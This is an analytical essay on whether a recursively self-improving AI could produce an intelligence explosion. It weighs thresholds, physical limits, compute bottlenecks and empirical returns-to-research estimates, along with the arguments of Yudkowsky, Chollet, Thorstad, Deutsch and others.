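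A defender of the threshold idea can explain any failure by placing the threshold just above the best candidate so far, unless they have to say where it is and why. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) places it at the point where an AI understands its own design well enough to work in a laboratory that designs AIs. It argues that an AI only good enough to do household chores would bring "growth as usual", because progress would still depend on how deeply and quickly humans can think. On this account, animals and all past software were below the threshold, and so were humans, in the sense that nobody understands the design of the brain.

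### A dog with a thousand years

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He used the question to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that thinks faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that thinks better. He added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

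For the mind itself, running faster is the same as having more time. If the dog would never reach a human insight, how much time it has had doesn't matter, and claim (2) cannot make up for claim (1) failing.

Real dogs are some evidence that a thousand years of dog life would not produce human insight. About 700 million dogs are alive, so together they live a thousand years every 45 seconds, and we know of no human insight that has resulted. But each of them starts from scratch and rarely lives to 20, whereas Vinge's dog could learn for a thousand years. Its memory would still limit it. A mind that can store n bits has at most 2^n possible states, so in unchanging surroundings it must eventually start repeating itself, unless it can keep records outside its head, which humans can do by writing but dogs cannot.

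In his 1949 lectures, von Neumann compared the brain with the computers of the day on speed and complexity. The brain had about a million times as many components, but each computer component was about 5,000 times faster, so by that count the brain could do 200 times as much per hour. Von Neumann thought this count overstated the computers' relative ability, partly because the number of possible connections rises with the square of the number of components. He also thought that some tasks require a minimum level of complexity.

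Extra speed helps a mind more if it is already capable. Loosemore argues that an AI with human-level thoughts at a thousand times human speed could go from school physics to relativity in a day. Einstein took nearly nine years, so three days would be a better estimate, but even that would transform science. If they never had to wait for the outside world, a society of such minds could go through the equivalent of ten thousand years of human history in ten years. They would not need to cross any threshold that humans have not already crossed, though strong superhumanity might require that.

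### The brain that does the improving

Yudkowsky argues that humans have improved everything except the brain, which does the improving. *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, an exchange on the mailing list SL4, describes such processes as "weakly self-improving". In these, something constant works on a growing stock, as evolution worked on the genes of human ancestors and as brains now work on culture. A complete feedback loop would require the growing stock to improve whatever works on it.

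The effect of closing the loop depends on how much better brains help. Let B be the quality of the brains that do the improving, and let s measure how strongly it affects their work:

dA/dt = kB^s A^r

If B is fixed, only r determines the shape of growth. If B rises in proportion to A, the returns exponent becomes r + s. The earlier candidate with r = 1/2 needs 612,000 years to gain a thousandfold if its brain never changes. If it can improve its brain as well, the time falls to 185,000 years when s is 1/4, and to 19,400 when s is 1. Improving the brain speeds up growth in both cases, but growth is hyperbolic only if r + s is above 1.

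Yudkowsky's evidence for strong returns comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become exponentially harder to find. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Improving brains may also be harder or easier for an engineer than it was for natural selection. A more cautious view in the SL4 exchange is that our ancestors crossed "some kind of critical threshold", but that there is no evidence that they were speeding up on the way there.

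Critics have objected that the brain does change, since it grows new cells in the hippocampus, an area involved in memory, and blind people who read Braille develop larger brain areas for their fingers. But the learning mechanisms that produce these changes stay the same. Critics have also objected that our ancestors chose clever mates, so brains have been shaping later brains for millions of years. This feedback loop is real but slow, and nobody in it chose a mate in order to improve the brain's design.

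The objection that a bare brain is the wrong candidate is harder to answer. Scientists think with notebooks, computers and colleagues, and most of that system has improved enormously. If we count the whole system as the candidate, claim (1) is true of humans. The defender then has to show that the brain, the part that hasn't changed, limits what the rest can do. The example with r = 1/2 shows how it might, but its values of r and s are invented, and nobody has measured s for human brains.

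### Reading a design and understanding it

*The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a post on LessWrong, disputes the idea that people failed to become superintelligent because they lacked access to their own design. It argues that they already have this access. Anyone can get their own DNA sequence for a few thousand dollars, but nobody has used it to start an intelligence explosion.

Readers of the post replied that an AI could change its code as well as read it. They also pointed out that DNA is more like the program of a robot that builds the brain than the brain's own program, and biologists find it almost unreadable. A programmer can test a change within minutes, but anyone who altered a few letters of DNA would have to wait years to see whether the child was more intelligent.

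People have since gained some ability to write DNA as well. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. This has not brought anyone close to redesigning the human brain, because nobody knows which changes to the DNA would be needed.

Access to a design is therefore different from understanding it, and this matters for AI too. The replies assume that an AI's design is in readable code, but a system that learns from data also contains a large set of numbers produced by training. One participant in the same discussion called the output of machine learning "basically a black box". Such an AI might be able to read and change every number in itself without knowing which changes would make it smarter. It would still have an advantage over humans, because it could alter copies of itself, test them quickly and keep the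 best.

Loosemore avoids this problem by assuming that at least some humans would understand the design of a human-level AI. He reasons that an AI with the full range of human abilities would then understand it too. The assumption may hold if people design the AI piece by piece, but not necessarily if they train it and don't understand the result.

Another participant suggested that no mind can fully understand itself, because understanding a system is more complex than the system's own thoughts. A reply gave the example of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. The rule for solving it is easy to understand, but solving it with 64 discs takes about 18 billion billion moves. Similarly, a mind could understand the procedure that produces its thoughts without being able to follow every step.

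### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch also believes in a threshold, but thinks that humans crossed it long ago and that there is no higher one. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything any other mind can, given enough time and memory. He compares this to the way any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch thinks that claiming some part of the world is forever beyond human understanding but open to other minds amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

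On this view, claim (1) is true of humans, so Deutsch needs another explanation for their long lack of progress. He argues that most societies in history were "static" because their cultures suppressed criticism and new ideas, and that lasting progress began only when the Enlightenment established a tradition of criticism.

Deutsch's view is hard to test, because no human could give an example of an idea that no human can grasp. Even if he is right, universality only determines what a mind can eventually understand. A 1980s home computer with enough added memory could run any program that a modern data centre can, though some would take longer than the age of the universe. In Turing's terms, two universal minds could still fall on either side of the critical level, with multiplication factors of 0.9 and 1.1.

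A universal explainer with far more speed and memory than any human could therefore far exceed the best humans in practically all intellectual work, which would make it a superintelligence. Deutsch replies that people could add the same speed and memory to themselves. That might prevent AI from surpassing humans, but the augmented humans would be superintelligent too.

### Blind search with unlimited time

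With infinite time, a candidate would not need to start with any intelligence. In 1973, the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that can solve any problem whose solutions a computer can check, as long as some program can find a solution. This method, called Levin search, runs all possible programs side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. It checks every answer and stops when one passes. If an l-bit program finds a solution in t steps, Levin search finds one in roughly 2^l × t steps.

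For a program of 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed about 10^120 operations in its history. With that many operations, Levin search could not reach programs longer than about 400 bits, or 50 typed characters. Nobody knows how short the program for a superintelligence could be, but 50 characters seems far too few. The search would also need a reliable test for superintelligence, which nobody has. Blind search must succeed in infinite time, but we can conclude almost nothing from this about candidates with thousands or even billions of years.

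Evolution is much more efficient than Levin search because it keeps partial successes and builds on them. It produced human minds within about four billion years of the first life, without foresight. This suggests that engineers, who have foresight, could do it faster. Turing expected this too when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. He compared changes to the machine with mutations, and the experimenter's judgment with natural selection. An experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to fix it, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

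Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom explain in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) why evolution's success may mislead us about how hard it is to produce intelligence. Observers can only find themselves where observers can exist, which creates a bias called an observer selection effect. Whether intelligent life evolves on one in ten suitable planets or one in a billion billion, a large enough universe will contain observers, and all of them will live on planets where it evolved. Our existence therefore doesn't show that intelligent life was likely to evolve.

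Shulman and Bostrom find that the force of this objection depends on how observers should reason from their own existence, which philosophers dispute. Some count our existence as evidence for theories on which there are more observers. This favours the theory that intelligence evolves easily, and can cancel out the selection effect. Others reject this inference, but can still use evidence that the selection effect distorts less. For instance, octopuses and crows are not our ancestors, and we could have existed even if they were stupid. Their intelligence suggests that evolving a fairly clever animal is not extremely hard.

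No other known lineage has reached the human level, so this evidence does not cover the last step, to human intelligence. Human ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only about six or seven million years ago. If the step from an ape's mind to a human one had been extremely unlikely, it could just as easily have taken hundreds of millions of years. The short time is some evidence that human intelligence is not very hard to reach from an ape's, but it doesn't show how hard it is to get from human intelligence to superintelligence.

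## What runs out before time does

Claim (4) in the argument is that no other input runs out. A candidate with unlimited time still needs energy, materials, researchers and experiments, and a shortage of any of these could stop its progress.

### Physical limits on computing

Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules per arithmetic operation, enough to erase about 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. Even if each operation has to erase 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 250,000 times the minimum. A computer that never erased anything would escape this limit, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973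 that such a computer is possible in principle.

Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second if all its mass became energy for computing. An H100 on its circuit board weighs roughly a kilogram and performs about 10^15. Even if each of these counts as 1,000 of Lloyd's simpler operations, his kilogram would be 5 × 10^32 times faster. If computers doubled in speed every two years, they would take more than two centuries to close that gap. The capacity of the whole universe is even further out of reach, since ten million H100s running for a century would perform about 3 × 10^31 operations, compared with Lloyd's estimate of 10^120 for the observable universe so far.

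These limits apply to any superintelligence, but they don't explain the lack of one. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kg and runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Physics would explain why none exists only if the limit were just above what a brain can do, and neither Landauer's result nor Lloyd's sets a limit that low.

Lower ceilings are possible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network far short of the best algorithm. Training data may also lack much of what a mind would need to learn. Nobody knows how far above the human level any of these ceilings is.

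### More research for the same progress

The best-known evidence of a nearer limit comes from a paper by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* compares research effort with the progress it produced. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pace known as Moore's law, but by 2014 keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. For the US economy as a whole, the paper found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity was growing no faster.

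The Moore's law figures are weaker evidence than they look for the sceptic's claim that self-improvement doesn't compound. In 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors. If twice as many transistors could have done twice as much chip research, the chips would have supplied far more effort than the next doubling needed, and progress would have sped up.

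Chips could not do the research themselves. Better chips ran better design tools, but chipmakers still had to hire people and buy equipment, and neither became millions of times more plentiful. The self-improvement loop was therefore not closed, which is enough to explain why Moore's law never led to an explosion. In the economy as a whole, by contrast, research effort grew faster than productivity, so even a closed loop would have slowed down.

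### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad uses the Moore's law figures in his case against the singularity hypothesis. He takes the hypothesis to be that the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above ours. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the accelerating growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad thinks a claim this extraordinary deserves a low probability until strong evidence supports it.

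His next premise is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish go first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, and to less than one in the 2000s. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers. He is probably right, but as he acknowledges, models that predict an explosion already include this difficulty. The Moore's law figures also show that progress can outpace effort even while ideas get harder to find.

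Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can become faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a similar limit for AI research. Suppose AI can do a share α of the research tasks and humans must do the rest. With unlimited computing power, research output can rise at most by a factor of

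1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. If σ is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for too little on another, and the limit when α is 90% is a factor of ten, as in Thorstad's example. With Tadepalli's preferred σ of 0.61 and the same α, the limit is about 370. It rises to about 134,000 when AI can do 99% of the tasks.

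The bottleneck therefore lasts only while the share of tasks left to humans stays constant. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate how fast this share is shrinking. He estimates that each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining work. This figure is based on the distribution of task lengths across 96 benchmark tasks, which may be quite different from the distribution inside an AI company.

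The physical constraints Thorstad describes mostly concern chipmaking. Chips overheat, new factories cost billions of dollars, and transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. These are good reasons to expect hardware to improve more slowly, but many current forecasts concern software that improves while running on existing hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that physical limits must eventually end any acceleration, but say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then.

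Thorstad's last premise is that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He reports that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Ord's point that gains can be linear on one scale but not on another applies to chess and Go. Some other measures, such as the accuracy of a forecast, have a maximum, so they couldn't grow exponentially for long however fast intelligence grew.

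Thorstad's criticism of the positive evidence is stronger. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average human, who designed nothing comparable. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. It can't show that large returns would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. Measurements of how AI progress responds to research effort would be better evidence, and most of those are recent.

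### A mind alone with its code

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, asks what a mind could gain by modifying only itself. He starts from Bostrom's formula, in which a system's rate of improvement equals the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate of improvement is constant and growth is linear.

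To find out whether recalcitrance would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which he regards as an essential part of intelligence. His ideal predictor starts with a prior, meaning how likely it considers each hypothesis before seeing any evidence, and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It can get better in four ways:

- It can calculate its updates more accurately, until they are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
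- It can start from a better prior, but it has no intelligent way to choose one, because any good reason to change its expectations would have to come from data.
- It can get better data, which has no known limit but requires contact with the world.

A mind that only rewrites its own code would therefore run short of hardware and data. Benthall says his argument is not decisive against an intelligence explosion, partly because it doesn't show how close today's systems are to the limits. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that better software alone halves the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level about every 4.5 months. Software already near the limit of its hardware could not keep improving at that rate.

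The shortage of data may affect some subjects much more than others. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. But models can already train on their own attempts at problems in mathematics and programming, because a computer can check the answers. AI research may be similar, since an AI can make a change and measure the result. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive. An AI that ran short of biological data might still get better at improving AI.

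### A million times more thinking

AI research also needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish four inputs that could run short: human labour, and the computing power for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training new models. A version with only two inputs is enough to show the problem:

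R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is labour of any kind, human or artificial, and K is computing power for experiments. All three equal 1 today. ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. The table shows how much research output rises if labour increases and computing power does not.

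| σ | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1 million | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | no limit |

The upper rows show the sceptic's case. If σ is 0.83, a millionfold increase in thinking raises research output 24-fold, and no increase, however large, could raise it more than 32-fold. Tom Davidson uses the same value (ρ = −0.2) in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

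Very large increases in labour are plausible. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, per day. An AI system produces roughly 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a human researcher a working day. If expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, those computers could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. But a company can't use the same chips to test ideas while they are running the 20 million researchers.

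The defender can reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Suppose σ is still 0.83 and labour rises a millionfold, but each experiment now needs only a thousandth of the computing power. K is then effectively 1,000, and research output rises about 10,400-fold instead of 24-fold. Even the 24-fold gain would fit two years of today's research into a month, at least until ideas became harder to find.

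Whether experiments do come to need less computing power depends on how large they have to be. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for AI research in two ways. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were strong substitutes. When they accounted for experiments having to grow with the largest models, σ was about 0 (the top row of the table). They warn that their data on research computing and wages are limited.

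Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the new algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to discover and test, which is a reason to worry about the second result. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and that better prediction methods may be possible. They consider the evidence on computing power mixed.

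### Measuring the returns

If AI did all the research and computing power for experiments were no obstacle, growth would accelerate only if progress outpaced the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In Jones's model of research, this means that λ must be greater than β. Recent papers usually report λ/β, which they call r. We call it the returns ratio to distinguish it from the returns exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either shows whether growth accelerates.

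Researchers estimate the returns ratio by comparing two growth rates. In Tadepalli's central estimate, AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, so the same computing power does 2.5 times as much work on a given task. The research staff of the leading AI companies grows by a factor of nearly 2.4 a year. Each doubling of research input therefore brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency. If AI did the research, doubling its efficiency would double the research workforce, which is slightly more than the next doubling of efficiency would require.

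The first of the recent estimates, however, implied that progress would fade. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho found a ratio of 0.83 for computer chess. A year later, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson put the ratio between 1 and 4. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, used a central value of 1.2 and simulated what would happen with a constant supply of computing power. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill found higher values but argue that the whole debate relies on unreliable data.

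| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

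Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. Suppose β is 1, AI does all the research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months. With the chess ratio of 0.83, each doubling takes longer than the last, so a thousandfold gain takes 6.7 years and the next one takes 22. With the ratio of 1.89 for language models, the first thousandfold gain takes less than ten months and the next takes less than a day.

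A ratio below 1 would rule out an explosion, but it wouldn't rule out large gains within a decade, because AI software is already improving so fast. A thousandfold gain in less than a day is not believable. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which sets a minimum time between generations unless developers find ways to improve AI without a new training run. Some research problems also have to be solved in order, however many researchers are available. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is based on this objection.

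All these estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the measured software gains may have depended on larger computers. Tadepalli cites work by Gundlach and colleagues that tried to separate out those gains. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more as models get larger. Only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Combining only that factor with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth would give a returns ratio of about 0.1. The true ratio could be higher, because most estimates leave out other gains, such as improvements to models after their main training and better tools for them to use.

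Tadepalli asks whether greater efficiency is enough for an explosion. The simplest models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a leading researcher in the field, which he finds implausible. In his model, an explosion requires AI both to do more work per unit of computing power and to become able to do more kinds of research task, with a returns ratio above 1 for each. He estimates the ratio for the range of tasks at 3.45, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

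When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Efficiency was the lower of the two ratios in 80% of the draws. His model also leaves out the computing power experiments need. If computing power is a serious bottleneck, an explosion is less likely than his figures suggest.

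### Which shortages AI would share

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues are more optimistic about bottlenecks in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) because they don't treat the rest of the economy as fixed. In their model, progress in one field of research helps others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with fully automated software research and 5% automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough.

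The argument over AI is therefore about which of these shortages it would also face. Human science had far more energy and matter available than it could use, but its supply of researchers depended on population and training, and better technology increased that supply only slowly. AI might avoid that shortage by multiplying its own researchers, but it would still face a shortage of experiments unless better software removed the need for them. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ lead to opposite forecasts on this point. We can't tell from the past which is right, because no candidate has yet had a millionfold increase in thinking with the same equipment.

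## Whether people, science and companies are self-improvers that failed to explode

The "why not already" argument is usually about people and human institutions. Clever people have had lifetimes to make themselves cleverer, science has had centuries, and some companies have set out to build tools for building better tools. None of them has become a superintelligence, but they fell short for different reasons, only some of which would apply to AI.

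### Clever people

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argues in his 2021 *New Yorker* essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" that the idea of an intelligence explosion becomes less plausible the more closely we examine its hidden assumptions, according to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. The economist Bryan Caplan had already challenged one such assumption, that smarter minds are better at making themselves smarter, in a post for Econlib (2013). He wrote that adults with high IQs don't usually become more intelligent over time, and neither do people who spend their lives studying intelligence, so he doubted that anyone else could.

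IQ is a poor measure of self-improvement. Testers compare each person with others of the same age and set the average at 100, so a steady IQ only means a steady rank, and a whole generation could improve without anyone's IQ changing. Measured against the old standards, scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century. But the usual explanations are better schooling, nutrition and health, not clever people redesigning their own minds. Caplan's observation still holds despite the problem with IQ, because we know of nobody who has raised their own intelligence in a way that made the next increase easier.

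Readers of the post gave two conflicting replies. Some said that people do improve their intelligence, by learning how to study and by using pencil, paper and computers. Others said that people can't, because they have no effective way to change how their brains work, whereas an AI could change its source code. Only the second reply explains why people haven't become superintelligent, because claim (1) would still be true of them under the first.

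People also run out of time. A fifty-year career is long enough to test for exponential growth only if the person starts out improving by about 14% a year, and nobody claims to have done that.

Caplan's second argument was that self-reinforcing processes level off in the real world. One reader replied that they could still level off at a very high point. Intelligence varies with brain size among humans, for example, and a brain with ten times as many neurons would be far outside the human range.

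Caplan ended with a rule of thumb for predictions that contradict everything he observes: "I'll believe it when I see it." Three years later he was still unconvinced, and wrote for Econlib (2016) that he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities before the ten years were up. His rule is a sensible guard against hype, but anyone who follows it gets no warning of something new.

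François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion" that if the brain mainly determined how well people solve problems, those with exceptional IQs would take over the world. Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that no genius has had a brain 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster.

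Yudkowsky added that sexual reproduction keeps human brains alike. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore evolve piece by piece and spread to almost everyone, so even the greatest geniuses have the same basic design as other people.

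He also asked why the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't prove that no human can walk on the Moon. This answers Chollet well, because it shows that the smartest members of a species don't mark the limit of intelligence. But it doesn't answer Caplan, because our ancestors did not become human by studying intelligence and applying what they learned. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is evidence that much greater intelligence is possible, but not that minds can reach it by improving themselves.

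### Chollet's model of science

Science is a better candidate for a self-improver than any person, since it has lasted for centuries and its discoveries help scientists make more. Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argued that it nevertheless progresses only linearly. The number of scientists doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and grew roughly tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, a 25,600-fold increase overall. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940.

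He argues that this happens because the first people in a field make the easy, important discoveries. He tested this with a simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries, each assigned a random impact and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each chooses the set of remaining discoveries that has the greatest total impact and takes no more than 100 units of effort in total. The table gives his averages over 100 trials for the first three researchers, with a simple formula for comparison.

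| Researchers so far (n) | Impact of the latest | Total impact | 801 × √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 801 | 801 | 801 |
| 2 | 310 | 1,111 | 1,133 |
| 3 | 246 | 1,357 | 1,387 |

Chollet mistakenly called this decline exponential. In an exponential decline, each researcher would achieve less than the previous one by the same percentage, but the second achieves 61% less than the first, and the third only 21% less than the second. The total is much closer to the square root of the number of researchers.

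We can see why by plotting each discovery as a point, with effort on the horizontal axis and impact on the vertical axis. Researchers first take the discoveries with the most impact per unit of effort, which fill a thin triangle beside the vertical axis. A triangle twice as wide contains twice as many discoveries, so it has twice the total impact. But these discoveries take twice as much effort on average, so they take four times the total effort. This pattern holds until researchers have achieved about two-thirds of the available impact, and then progress slows towards a ceiling.

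With a square-root law, exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress, not linear progress. If total effort grows tenfold every 50 years, total impact grows about 3.2-fold in the same period. An AI that did research in proportion to its total discoveries so far would improve at a constant rate, as in the r = 0 law, so it would keep improving without exploding, whereas Chollet predicted stagnation.

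The stagnation came from Chollet's second model, in which each discovery an AI makes has a fixed fraction of the previous one's impact. The total then has a ceiling, however quickly the discoveries come. He justified the fixed fraction with the simulation, which doesn't support it. He did allow that an AI with enough big discoveries ahead of it might progress exponentially at first. He said he had no data on how impact and effort vary, and told readers to treat the model as something they had read "on a random blog".

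### Linear by what measure?

Without the model, Chollet's case depends on his observation that science progresses linearly. His 2017 essay made the broader claim that self-improving systems in general cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky replied that world GDP plainly refutes this. He argued that the economy has kept growing exponentially in recent history because people deliberately work around bottlenecks, and that otherwise it would have "run out of wheat in 1200 CE".

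Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but thinks that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientific advances help produce further advances. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build new computers.

GDP is enough to refute Chollet's general claim, but it is a poor measure of science, because it also rises when there are more workers and machines. Chollet prefers to look at how much significant discovery each period contains, which he calls the "temporal density of significance" in AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. In a note he later added to his 2012 post, he cites supporting data from a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. Physicists did not rate the later discoveries higher than the early ones.

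This measure is ambiguous too. Someone who calls two discoveries equally important might mean that each added the same amount to physics, or that each doubled what physicists could explain. If discoveries stayed equally important over time, progress would be linear in the first case and exponential in the second. Felten had the same problem with chess ratings.

An intelligence explosion depends on whether advances speed up research more than the increasing difficulty of the problems slows it down. We can't infer from twentieth-century physics whether this is true of AI research, because discovering a new particle doesn't make physicists smarter or more numerous.

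Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent progress in physics, mathematics and medicine has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies, and would not expect a unified agent to have this problem. He also concedes that people may be running out of physics to discover. Bureaucracy can't be the whole explanation, because chipmakers compete fiercely and still needed 18 times as much research effort to keep up with Moore's law. If the main cause is that the problems get harder, an AI would face harder problems too.

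### Brains and their surroundings

Chollet objects more broadly that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving a brain alone achieves little. He writes that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", with few opportunities to use a better brain. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems.

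Yudkowsky answers the theorem with a rule for predicting coin tosses, Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

(M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 1,000 heads in a row, Laplace's rule puts the probability of another head at 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%. Someone who considered every possible sequence of tosses equally likely would still say 50%. Averaged over all possible sequences, Laplace's rule guesses correctly no more often than chance, but it does much better in a world where some coins are biased. The real world is full of patterns, so one mind can be better than another at nearly every problem that actually comes up. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore doesn't rule out superintelligence.

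The dependence on culture is a more serious difficulty. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind introduced in 2017 to play the board game Go. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and no individual could have reinvented it alone. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed all human players after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky sees no strong reason why a more general AI couldn't surpass human skill at reasoning or scientific investigation in the same way.

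One reason is that a computer can simulate Go perfectly. AlphaGo Zero played about 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day, and the rules determined who won each one. Most sciences have no simulator that accurate or that fast. AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can do without human culture when it can get its own experience quickly, but not how quickly an AI could get the experience it needs to do science.

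The two also disagree about what limits AI research. Chollet says human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster but their computers did not, progress might be 50 times faster, because the researchers would run smaller experiments to save time. He thinks computers a thousand times faster would speed up today's research by at most a factor of five.

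In the two-input formula for research output, Yudkowsky's fiftyfold gain from a thousandfold increase in thinking requires σ to be about 1.08, which means that extra thinking can make up for a lack of experiments fairly well. If σ were close to 0, Chollet would be right, and faster brains would add almost nothing. One of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates supports Yudkowsky, and the other supports Chollet.

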